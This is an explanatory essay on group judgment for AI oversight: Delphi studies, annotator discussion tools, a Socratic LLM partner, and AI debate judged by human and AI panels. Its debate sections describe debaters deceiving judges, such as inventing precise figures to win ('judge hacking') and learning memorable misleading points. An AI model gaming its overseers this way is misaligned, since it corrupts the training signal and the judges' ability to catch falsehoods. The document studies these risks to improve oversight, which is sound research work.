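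Anonymity did not stop some members of the chat groups from dominating by writing more messages, even though all were strangers online with no reputations to defer to. Groups were more likely to improve if their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. Talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy, as Dalkey had said of meetings. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát recommend ensuring that everyone contributes equally. For written notes, that could mean setting a length limit and collecting one from each reviewer before anyone reads the others'.

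The experiments also used different baselines. RAND compared discussion with the median of individual answers, while Navajas and colleagues compared it with the mean, which is more sensitive to wild guesses. This makes the average of the 1,400 people a weaker benchmark than it seems, but it can't explain the whole benefit of discussion, because Navajas and colleagues removed the most extreme answers and their groups also beat a simulated median rule.

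The number of separate groups is probably more important. RAND tested whether one group did better by talking. In Buenos Aires, one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and averaging two groups' agreed answers was no more accurate than averaging their ten members' first answers. Averaging the agreed answers did better only with three or more groups. Discussion made members of the same group more alike but pushed different groups further apart. The groups could therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their answers cancelled some of them.

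The final individual answers followed the same pattern. Averaging answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging answers from the same number of people who had talked to each other. The average of five people's answers, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

So the two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. A single panel of five that talks before deciding is like one of RAND's groups, and can't expect to gain much from discussion on questions that nobody can look up. An organiser with 20 overseers could get more from discussion by splitting them into four panels that never communicate with each other. The panels' errors stay separate because the panels have no contact, and hiding names inside each panel would not have the same effect.

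None of these participants could check a source. A single panel may gain much more when its members can, as with the note about page nine, but the organiser still needs a way to tell whether they checked.

### How to tell earned agreement from false consensus

Agreement looks the same whether overseers checked the evidence or copied each other, so an organiser has to look at how the panel reached it. That requires a record of each overseer's first verdict. The most informative tests also need some items with known answers, which the organiser can mix into the ordinary work.

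For pass/fail verdicts, the most useful measure compares how often members of the initial majority switch sides when the minority is right and when it is wrong. If 30% switch when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, reviewers can tell good objections from bad ones at least some of the time. If 15% switch in both cases, the notes are changing minds without helping anyone find the truth. Counting all switches together would hide this difference.

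For numerical scores, an organiser can estimate Dalkey's two pulls separately:

change in score = a × (median − first score) + b × (truth − first score)

Here a is the pull of the median and b is the pull of the right score. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a reviewer who starts at 40, when the median is 60 and the right score is 70, would move up by 9 points, 6 of them from following the group. If b is close to zero over many items, the reviewers are converging without learning anything about the answer. The test needs items on which the median is far from the right score, because otherwise both pulls are toward nearly the same score.

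The organiser should also check how often unanimous verdicts are right, separately for first and revised verdicts. If unanimous first verdicts are right 95% of the time and unanimous revised ones 85%, the revised ones need more follow-up checks. The difference wouldn't prove that sharing reasons did harm, because panels that start out unanimous have mostly judged easy items, while exchanging reasons can also produce unanimity on hard ones. But treating both kinds of unanimity as equally reliable would let more errors through.

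When an item has no known answer, such as the chance that a model would help with a serious cyberattack, an organiser can test for false consensus by giving the item to several separate panels. If the five members of each panel judge independently and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, the panels' means should have a standard deviation of about 4.5 (10 divided by the square root of 5). Suppose that after discussion the standard deviation within panels falls to 5, but the panels' means have a standard deviation of 9. Five independent judges with that much agreement would produce means with a standard deviation of only about 2.2, so each panel's mean is far less reliable than its members' agreement makes it look.

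A gap like this means that the organiser should average several panels instead of trusting one panel's agreement. It doesn't mean that the discussions made the answers worse. In Buenos Aires, the groups moved apart while their combined answer became more accurate. If all the overseers have the same blind spot, separate panels will agree on the same wrong answer, and the test will miss the error.

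The reasons people give for switching are also useful. Fish and colleagues used a text box that appeared when participants changed a score, and a review panel could do the same. An answer like "I opened the paper and the theorem requires a bounded domain" gives the organiser a check to repeat, unlike "On reflection, I agree with the others." Since people may not notice what influenced them, the organiser should ask what they checked and found, rather than whether the majority swayed them.

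A training exercise could directly measure how much reviewers conform to the majority. As in the experiment with medical school faculty, the organiser would show reviewers made-up scores attributed to anonymous colleagues, chosen at random to be higher or lower than their own, and tell them afterwards that the scores were made up. Random scores contain no information about the output, so any average movement towards them shows how much reviewers change their scores just from seeing other scores. If reviewers move about as much when shown real scores without reasons, their agreement is poor evidence that the panel is right.

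## What happens when data annotators exchange reasons?

Most of the Delphi and discussion experiments asked people to answer from memory. Data annotators usually have the item and written guidelines in front of them, so they can check a colleague's reason before accepting it. Many annotation tasks also have known answers, so researchers can tell whether exchanging reasons helped.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

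One common annotation task is to decide whether a sentence states that a person lived in a place. For example, a sentence might say that a man died "in his home in London". One annotator might accept "lived in London" because people live in their homes, while another might reject it because the sentence doesn't say how long he had been there.

The developer can ask more annotators and take the majority label, which requires no rationales. Alternatively, a senior annotator can decide the case after reading any rationales the two annotators wrote. The original labels then stay independent, because the reasons influence only the senior annotator. The developer can also let the two annotators discuss the sentence and label it again. Finally, the developer can revise the guidelines, for example by stating that having a home in a city counts as living there. Every later annotator then sees the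 reason as a rule, without learning who proposed it or how many people agreed.

These methods differ in how far a mistake spreads. A senior annotator who accepts a bad reason mislabels one sentence, but annotators who follow a bad rule can mislabel every similar sentence in the dataset.

### Reading a counter-argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested written arguments on the "lived in" task with crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. The official rules are less simple than they seem. For example, someone who holds national office in a country counts as living there, but someone who merely works there does not. The researchers picked sentences that earlier annotators had often mislabelled.

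Workers who only labelled the sentences were right 59% of the time. Workers who also justified each label, read an argument for the opposite label and could then change their answer were right 71% of the time. But their labels were already 66% accurate before they read the opposing argument, so seven of the twelve points may have come from knowing that they would have to explain themselves. Those seven points could also possibly reflect less careful workers quitting when they had to write, although dropout rates were similar. If explaining caused the early gain, an organiser can get much of the benefit and keep verdicts independent by requiring a rationale with each first verdict.

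Reading other people's arguments was riskier. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers switched away from correct answers after reading bad arguments as switched to them after reading good ones. Workers changed 46% of their answers when researchers wrote the arguments, compared with 20% when other workers did, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections. In pilot tests, workers who saw arguments for both sides before giving a first label did no better than those who saw none.

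Drapeau and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from bad arguments by keeping only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a reading-level formula. With this filter, MicroTalk labelled 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 64% for the best voting method at the same cost. Extra voters stopped helping after the first three or four, because the majority was wrong on many sentences. The filter may not work elsewhere. The researchers chose it after trying other tests, and the team that built MicroTalk's successor found it had little effect in their own pilots.

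### Arguing back

A MicroTalk worker reads a ready-made argument and can't reply to it. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), workers who disagreed argued with each other in a live chat instead.

Workers first took a quiz on the guidelines, with feedback on each answer, and the researchers dismissed those who kept failing. The remaining workers then practised recognising good arguments by choosing the best justification from a list. The wrong options had common faults, such as failing to cite a rule or reading too much into the sentence. In pilots, arguments that cited the guidelines had been more persuasive, so the researchers rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names that workers could quote.

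Each worker then labelled every sentence alone and gave a reason. Software paired workers whose labels differed and opened a chat that showed both reasons. They could argue for as long as they liked, either could end the chat, and both could change their labels afterwards. Two workers never discussed the same sentence twice, but one worker could discuss it with several partners. In 16% of the chats that reached the correct label, someone explicitly reused reasoning from an earlier chat, though wrong arguments could spread in the same way.

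In a test on 23 difficult sentences, 38 workers used the chat and 12 read a single written counter-argument, as in MicroTalk. Chatting raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a counter-argument raised it by 6.8 points.

Each chat took about 225 seconds of a worker's time and paid 50 cents, compared with 14 seconds and five cents for reading and responding to a written argument. On average, workers who chatted spent about 29 minutes on seven or eight sentences, while those who read arguments spent about four minutes on all 23. Workers spent much of the chat time waiting for replies, so Chen and colleagues expect that chats would be much cheaper if partners didn't have to be online at the same time.

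A second task came from the word game Codenames. Workers had to find the one word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In one training question, the options were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". All three fit a positive clue, but "business" is related to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Chatting raised accuracy among 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%.

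That comparison uses the workers' own first answers as the baseline, rather than a vote. If 12 people are each right two-thirds of the time and their errors are independent, more than half of them will be right about 82% of the time. The most popular answer would be right even more often, because the wrong answers would be spread across several words. Voting alone might therefore have produced a good part of the gain.

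Both tasks had answers that one worker could demonstrate to another. The researchers wrote the Codenames questions to have a single best answer and prepared a refutation of every alternative. In the "lived in" task, a worker could quote the rule that decided the answer. When workers in that task changed their labels, the transcripts suggest that an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases and that they had learned something about the rules in 18%. Chen and colleagues present Cicero as a method for objective questions, so these results provide little evidence about items without a correct answer.

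The misapplied theorem on page nine suits Cicero because two reviewers could settle it with the cited paper open. Four minutes of discussion also adds little to a technical review that can take hours. Discussion may not be worth the time for simple labels, and Chen and colleagues recommend argument only for the most difficult or consequential items.

### Which disagreements can people settle?

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) let workers say that a case could not be settled, whereas Cicero's designers assumed that every disagreement had a right answer. Workers labelled sentences about where people had lived or died, and labelled Amazon reviews as sarcastic or not, with 40 items in each set. After labelling alone, they discussed disputed items in groups of two or three, under pseudonyms. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

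The workers reported different causes of disagreement in the two tasks. Before discussion, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement about the sentences, compared with 4% for the reviews. For the reviews, 43% expected the cause to be contradictory evidence, such as a text with both sarcastic and sincere passages. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed contradictory evidence, a vague definition or personal taste.

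However, groups settled disputes about sarcasm at least as readily as disputes about the sentences, after the researchers controlled for other factors. Reaching agreement through discussion therefore doesn't prove that an item had a right answer. Workers earned a 50-cent bonus for each disputed item on which the whole group chose the expert answer, which may have encouraged them to agree. Most items had no expert answer, and the researchers ended up paying every group that agreed on a label.

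The experiment also tested, on sentences with known answers, whether workers improved without hearing each other's reasons. Workers in one comparison group simply reconsidered their labels, while those in another first saw who had agreed and disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably. Workers who discussed the sentences did better than both groups, so the reasons seem to have mattered more than learning who disagreed. The comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members, too few to rule out a small benefit from reconsidering.

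Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their procedure discouraged people from blindly following the majority. In groups that began with a two-to-one split, the majority's label won about half the time. But the remaining cases include groups that never agreed, so the result does not show that minorities often persuaded majorities. It is compatible with the crowd classification problem, in which wrong majorities usually remain majorities.

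Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right. This finding complicates the advice from research on online chat groups to make everyone contribute equally. Perhaps people wrote more when they had found something decisive, while the others had little to add. If so, a length limit on notes could hold back the person who most needs the space.

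### A questioning machine instead of a colleague

Live discussion requires several people to be available at once. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the human partners with the language model Claude 3 Haiku. They prompted it to ask Socratic questions about people's reasoning, stay impartial and use no outside knowledge. It was meant to draw out the annotator's own reasons, not to suggest a label.

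Each of 133 participants labelled one review and one sentence from the same sets of 40, discussed each item with the model, and could then change their labels. The researchers compared the results with the earlier data from human groups.

| | Socratic model | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm labels changed | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Sentence labels changed | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Sentence labels correct, before | 53.5% | 47.2% |
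| Sentence labels correct, after | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| "Very sure" of label, before | 57.5% | 65.7% |
| "Very sure" of label, after | 85.3% | 66.4% |

The difference in changed sarcasm labels could be due to chance. The larger gain in accuracy does not come from a fair comparison between models and people. The researchers recruited participants for the two methods from different websites, several years apart, and did not assign them at random. Everyone who talked to the model discussed both items with it, whereas the figures for human groups include many labels that nobody discussed.

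The accuracy figures for the model also cover only 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 afterwards. For 45 of the 71, the correct label was that the sentence did not express the relation, so someone who always chose that label would have got only one fewer right than the participants did after talking to the model. Participants chose it 28 times before the conversation and 38 times afterwards. Khadar and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state a relation explicitly, which would push them towards this label. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a general shift towards one label.

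Confidence rose by 28 points, much more than accuracy. The model's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one participant reported feeling surer because the chatbot had understood the explanation. But the model had received only one side of the argument, and another participant called the experience "an echo chamber". The study also had no comparison group that wrote out its reasons without a partner, and the MicroTalk results suggest that writing out reasons might have helped by itself.

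One advantage of a Socratic model over a colleague is that annotators don't see each other's verdicts. Their errors can still become correlated if one model nudges them all the same way. The model also can't replace a colleague who has noticed something the annotator missed, because it mostly works with what the annotator already thinks.

### Unclear items and opposing views

Sometimes people disagree because an item is unclear, and discussion will not supply the missing information. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured this ambiguity separately from disagreement. Each annotator marked the range of scores they would accept instead of giving a single score. Someone who finds an item ambiguous marks a wide range, while two people who disagree mark ranges that barely overlap.

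An item's ambiguity is the average width of its ranges. The disagreement measure has to correct for width, because wide ranges overlap more often by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, one annotator's agreement with another is

agreement = share of own range covered by the other's − width of the other's range

With two annotators, an item's disagreement is the negative of their average agreement score. If one marks the range 0.2 to 0.4 and the other 0.6 to 0.8, ambiguity and disagreement are both 0.2. If they mark 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, ambiguity rises to 0.6 but disagreement falls to −0.23, because the ranges overlap more than chance would predict.

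Annotators received more context to reduce ambiguity. When rating the toxicity of a Wikipedia comment, meaning how rude or hostile it was, they also saw the comment it replied to. To address disagreement, two or three other people discussed an item and wrote a guideline that would settle similar cases. New annotators then used these guidelines without seeing the discussions or anyone's ratings.

Context cut ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, and guidelines cut disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. In a second task, rating how similar two words are, the reductions were 21.4% and 22.2%. Each tenth contained only five items, which the researchers had picked for their extreme scores. Such scores tend to be less extreme when new people rate the same items, but this is unlikely to explain all of the reductions, because giving guidelines for the ambiguous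 items and context for the disputed ones produced no significant reduction.

When Chen and Zhang analyzed all the items, context still significantly reduced ambiguity in both tasks. Adding guidelines to every item had no significant effect on either measure, perhaps because some guidelines were too narrow or vague to help with new cases. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem lowered both average scores, but not significantly.

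They also measured only the uncertainty of the ratings, not their accuracy. Under one of the new rules, statements about policies rather than people counted as not toxic. Annotators who follow that rule will agree more often, but only because a few strangers have decided a question the annotators might have disagreed on.

### When the spread of views is the data

Suppose a developer wants to know how many people would find a joke offensive, and the true figure is 20%. Each annotator's reaction is one observation of the population. If annotators discuss the joke in random groups of five, and each group settles on its initial majority view, only about 6% of annotators will label it offensive. A model trained on those labels would greatly underestimate how many people find the joke offensive.

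The labels here are meant to capture the distribution of annotators' first reactions, so letting annotators persuade each other is an error of method, however good their arguments are. On a factual item, by contrast, convergence might bring them closer to the truth. Some annotators may also be swayed more than others. In the experiment with medical school faculty, women changed their scores more often than men after seeing other reviewers' scores. If the same happens in annotation, the final labels will under-represent the first reactions of annotators who give way more readily.

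Majority voting also hides minority views, but a developer who keeps the individual labels can recover those views. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) describes preserving minority opinions by representing the correct answer as a distribution of labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, to model each group's perspective. Both approaches would be less reliable if the annotators had already talked to each other, because people who had merely influenced one another could look like a group with shared values.

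The way a developer organises discussion can also discourage dissent. If only annotators who disagree have to discuss an item, those with unusual views do more work, which Khadar and colleagues warn could reduce their pay. Annotators might also learn to give the expected answer to save time. Schaekermann and colleagues guarded against this by giving extra labelling tasks to workers who had few disputes to discuss.

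Sometimes, though, a developer wants everyone to apply the same standard. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people report their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's standard. If a company has decided that its chatbot must never mock a religion, annotators can usefully discuss whether a joke breaks that rule. The company should still choose the rule itself, rather than adopt whatever the first few annotators happened to agree on.

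### When people disagree because they misread

Some apparent disagreements about values come from mistakes. An annotator may label a comment hateful without noticing that it quotes an insult in order to condemn it. One worker in the sarcasm task realised only on rereading that an entire review was a joke. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* cites a taxonomy that separates subjective disagreement from disagreement caused by carelessness, ambiguity or missing information. A developer who preserves every label as a valid perspective will record some of these mistakes as minority opinions.

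A developer has good reason to let annotators share information about an item, but not to let them converge on a judgment. An annotator who points out that the second sentence of a comment is a quotation corrects a misreading without telling anyone how to feel about the comment. The same is true of pointing out an overlooked guideline. The developer can then ask everyone to label the item again in private and keep both sets of labels.

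Correcting misreadings may not reduce disagreement. When Chen and Zhang gave annotators the preceding comment for every item, average disagreement about toxicity rose by 3.5%. The increase fell short of their threshold for significance, but it has a plausible explanation. People who are unsure what a comment means may accept a wide range of ratings, and find that they disagree only once they understand it.

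An annotator might write that people in their community hear a certain phrase as a threat. This may be new to outsiders, but an outsider who changes a label because of it may be reporting the community's reaction instead of their own. A developer can avoid mixing the two by asking annotators separately whether they find the phrase threatening and whether they think members of that community would.

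Exchanging reasons can be useful even when nobody changes a label. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled hate speech together. They came to understand each other's perspectives better, and the researchers learned how each annotator interpreted the labels. A developer who needs to know why a population is divided could collect independent labels before holding such discussions.

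## Do panels judge AI debates better after talking to each other?

The crowdworkers who argued over "lived in" labels could settle a dispute by quoting a rule, but overseers of more capable AI systems will often have no such rule and no practical way to check an answer themselves. Methods for supervising AI in this situation are called scalable oversight. In AI debate, one of the best-known methods, overseers read arguments from two AI systems before deciding. If the systems have already made the case for each side, the overseers may have little left to tell each other.

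### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the first system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the second recommends Bali. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought about passports can still follow the exchange.

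The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, systems trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. In a debate about the twelve-page answer, one system might say that the theorem on page nine requires a bounded domain, and the other would have to show that the domain is bounded. The judge could then decide the debate by checking that one point.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters usually choose which answer the AI defends, and often choose the wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges and found that debate beat this kind of consultancy on every task. Judges also did better with debate than with no help when the debaters could read a text that the judges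 could not see. On other tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the results of that comparison were mixed.

Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In a quarter of these wrong decisions, or about 3% of all debates, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence, which a colleague might have caught. But most of the wrong decisions happened because the debater on the correct side argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. Similarly, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Another judge who has read only the same debate can't supply evidence that the debater left out.

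### Why use a jury?

A developer would use the judges' decisions to train the debaters, so the kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random errors should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. Random errors don't reward any particular way of lying. But if a judge reliably trusts anyone who cites precise figures, a debater can win more often by inventing some, and training will reinforce this habit, which researchers call judge hacking.

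A jury of people with different weaknesses would be harder to exploit. A trick that fools 30% of potential judges will fool one randomly chosen judge 30% of the time, but a majority of seven independent judges only about 13% of the time. If most people share the weakness, however, a jury does worse than a single judge. Irving and colleagues had already suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or giving better judges more weight.

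AI judges may be too alike to benefit. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

The calculation for seven judges assumes that they vote separately. If they talk first, a debater may need to fool only the judge whom the others tend to follow. But a judge who notices the trick could explain it to the rest. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among its open questions whether discussion before rating improves alignment and whether pooling ratings weighted by confidence does.

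### Discussion after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both ideas in experiments with 507 human participants. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the country had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

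Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn. Each copy had to defend the statement the researchers assigned to it. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

In the main discussion experiment, 127 people chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the debate and answered again, still alone, so the procedure was blind-first. Next, they joined a typed chat in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. A researcher acted as a neutral coordinator and posted prepared messages encouraging everyone to take part. Participants did not learn who the others were or whether they were human. Finally, each person answered a third time and did not have to agree with the group.

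Other participants read a debate without discussing it, questioned a single AI consultant, or discussed the debate with two AI models. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the true statement at each stage.

| | People | At the start | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
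| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among people who only read a debate, 19 switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Consultancy, in which people hear only one side, did not make them more accurate but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, so it may make people feel better informed when they are not. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

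Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right after reading the debate and 79 were right after talking about it. Six switched to the true statement and seven switched away from it. About one person in ten changed their answer, much as in the simulated forecasting groups of Bolger and colleagues. Discussion also didn't improve accuracy among the 50 participants who had started with a false belief about the general subject, as 24 were right before the chat and 24 were right after it.

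The experiment can't rule out a small effect. If participants changed their minds independently, the result would be compatible with anything from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about five. The range may be wider, because people in the same chat influence each other. Still, an improvement as large as the 16.7 points that crowdworkers gained by arguing in Cicero seems very unlikely here.

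Participants became more confident during the chat but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 66 after it, then to 71 after discussion. Before discussion, the more confident participants were more often right. When Carro and colleagues combined participants from the debate-only and discussion experiments, about 61% were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. An organiser who wants to use confidence to decide which verdicts need another check should record it before overseers talk, because discussion may raise confidence in some wrong verdicts enough that they are not checked.

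### Why didn't talking help?

Everyone in a chat had read the same debate, knew little about the subject and had no other source to consult. The debaters had probably already made the main arguments for both statements. The model by Srinivasan and colleagues includes a similar case, in which rationales add nothing.

Research on AI judges suggests that an extra argument is useful when it changes what the judge checks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), moving from consultancy to debate reduced errors by 7.4 percentage points for one pair of AI models but only 1.2 points for another. The opposing argument led the judge in the first pair to check some claims it had previously accepted, while in the second it was just "another argumentative voice to defer to". Panel members who chat can easily defer to a colleague's opinion in the same way, unless the colleague points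 to something specific in the debate.

Judges might gain more from another round of debate than from talking to each other, because the debaters know things the judges don't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weakened AI judge to train other models through debate. Letting the first debater reply to the second's criticism raised this judge's accuracy almost to that of a stronger judge that saw no reply. An experiment could test this with human judges by giving half the panels a fourth round of debate instead of a discussion.

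The participants who talked to two AI models did get arguments from more knowledgeable partners. Each model defended one of the two statements, so the discussion was partly a second debate. Nine people switched to the true statement and six switched away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose by another five points, from 71 to 76.

### Did voting work better?

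Carro and colleagues report larger gains from voting than from discussion, but they simulated the votes. They took answers that people had given alone after reading the same debate and sorted them into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority was right in 45 groups, or 62.5%.

A confidence-weighted vote, which adds up the confidence ratings on each side, was right in 47 of 72 groups (65.3%). If two people choose the first statement with ratings of 40 and 45, and one person chooses the second with a rating of 90, the second wins by 90 to 85. An ordinary majority vote was right in two fewer groups, a difference too small to show that weighting by confidence works better.

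Voting also ended up about as accurate as discussion, after which 62.2% of individuals were right. Voting gained more because it started lower. Before the debate, the majority was right in only 43.1% of the artificial groups, while 52.0% of people in the discussion experiment were right. Some of this gap comes from who took part. About 61% of people in the discussion experiment began with a true belief about the general subject, but only half of the artificial groups had a majority who did.

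Measuring the accuracy of majority verdicts rather than of individual judges also exaggerates changes around 50%. Suppose a debate raises each judge's chance of being right from 45% to 60%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority's chance of being right rises from 42.5% to 64.8%, a gain of more than 22 points from the same individual improvement.

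A fairer test would compare the majority in each chat group before and after its members talked, or randomly assign panels to vote with or without a discussion. Only 13 of the 127 people switched during the chats, so few of those groups' majorities can have changed. The figures suggest that a panel like this one could skip the discussion and lose little, which would save several minutes per item and avoid the rise in confidence, but they don't show that voting beats discussion.

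### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges, all released before 2026. These models could answer many of the questions correctly before reading a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 85% of the time. To create disagreement, the researchers instructed each judge to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject.

Each panel had three or seven judges, with a majority of one for either the true belief or the false one. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew at random from five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their judges received different demographic descriptions, such as a religion and a political affiliation. After judging the debate alone, the judges exchanged their main points, replied to each other and gave a final answer.

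| Panel | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

When the panels had to reach a consensus, the researchers counted each panel's answer; in the other rows, they counted individual judges' answers. Only the fall under forced consensus and the improvement in diverse seven-judge panels were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

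Requiring consensus reduced accuracy most in panels whose majority held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. But the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened 4.1% of the time. If most of those panels had started with a correct majority, deadlock could explain much of the overall five-point fall. A real oversight system could send deadlocked cases to someone else instead of treating them as errors.

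In diverse seven-judge panels, discussion raised accuracy by six points, but about half of that gain only recovered what the judges had lost while reading the debate. They had been right 61.3% of the time before reading it. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different demographic descriptions produced the gain, because the researchers changed both together.

AI judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than those in the majority, as people often do. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges switched during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Part of the second gap may come from judges following the prompt, which told them they should all end up choosing the same statement.

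The next table compares how often minority judges gave up a correct answer with how often they gave up a wrong one. If a panel uses reasons well, the first figure should be low and the second high.

| Panel, no consensus required | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven uniform judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
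| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the correct answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one, even though they had been more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference in uniform three-judge panels could easily be due to chance, and judges with a false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly. The contrast between uniform and diverse panels is more convincing, at least with seven judges, where it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

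Diversity may have helped because some models resisted the false belief. Diverse panels were already more accurate than uniform ones before the debate, so more of their members may have reached a correct answer despite their instructions and been able to explain it to the others. Copies of one model with the same false belief are much less able to correct each other.

Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not reliably improve accuracy under any procedure. The design made this likely for majority votes, because half of the panels had a majority with a false belief. If every judge followed the instructions, voting would be right about 50% of the time at any panel size. Panels whose errors arise naturally might benefit more from extra members. The prompts also told judges not to use their general knowledge, which a real overseer would want them to use.

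### Other ways to exchange reasons about a debate

The human chats were typed and anonymous, but people could still see how others leaned and could respond to whoever wrote most. The organiser could instead collect a separately written rationale from each overseer, remove any mention of the verdict, and show the rationales to everyone. One overseer might write, "The second debater never explains how Concorde could carry passengers if supersonic flight was not viable," and the others could check this by rereading the debate. Carro and colleagues did not test this kind of exchange.

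They also recruited people without specialist knowledge, and experts might have more to share. An aviation historian could tell the others about the US ban, and someone with access to sources could confirm it. Like RAND's added facts, this would give the panel new evidence rather than more opinions about the same debate. It would also give the others a reason to defer to the historian, who might be wrong on a different question.

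Overseers could also talk before reading the debate. They might agree on what evidence would settle the question, which could help them notice if neither debater provides it. But they might form a shared expectation that a debater could exploit. Everyone in the experiment read the debate alone first, so its results apply only to discussion after reading.

The experiment could not test the main argument for juries because its debaters did not learn from the judges' decisions. In training, debaters would adapt to whichever panel judged them. If the judges talked to each other, debaters might learn to make misleading points that were easy to remember and repeat. A developer could test this by training one set of debaters with juries that vote separately and another with juries that talk first, then comparing how often each set wins while defending a false answer.

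## Does it matter whether the reasons come from a person or an AI?

Suppose the note about the theorem on page nine came from an AI system instead of a colleague. The other reviewers could still check it by opening the cited paper. But if the note were wrong, the error might be harder to recognise, and it could mislead the whole panel at once.

### How an AI's note differs from a colleague's

A colleague who is unsure often writes a short or hesitant note, but a language model can write an equally fluent rationale for a right or wrong verdict. Readers therefore learn little about whether the model's verdict is right from how well the rationale is written.

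Members of a panel will also usually read the same AI note, so any mistake in it reaches all of them, whereas colleagues who write their own notes may make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five reviewers is right 70% of the time when working alone, and that the AI is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that each reviewer adopts the AI's verdict half the time and ignores it otherwise.

| | Majority right without the AI's note | Majority right with it |
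|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 84% | 97% |
| When the AI is wrong | 84% | 24% |
| Overall | 84% | 90% |

The overall figure is high, but the AI alone would have been right just as often. The organiser needs the reviewers most in the tenth of cases that the AI gets wrong, and in those cases the note cut their chance of reaching the right verdict from 84% to 24%. If each reviewer had instead read a note from a different AI, and the AIs' errors were independent, the majority would have been right 94% of the time.

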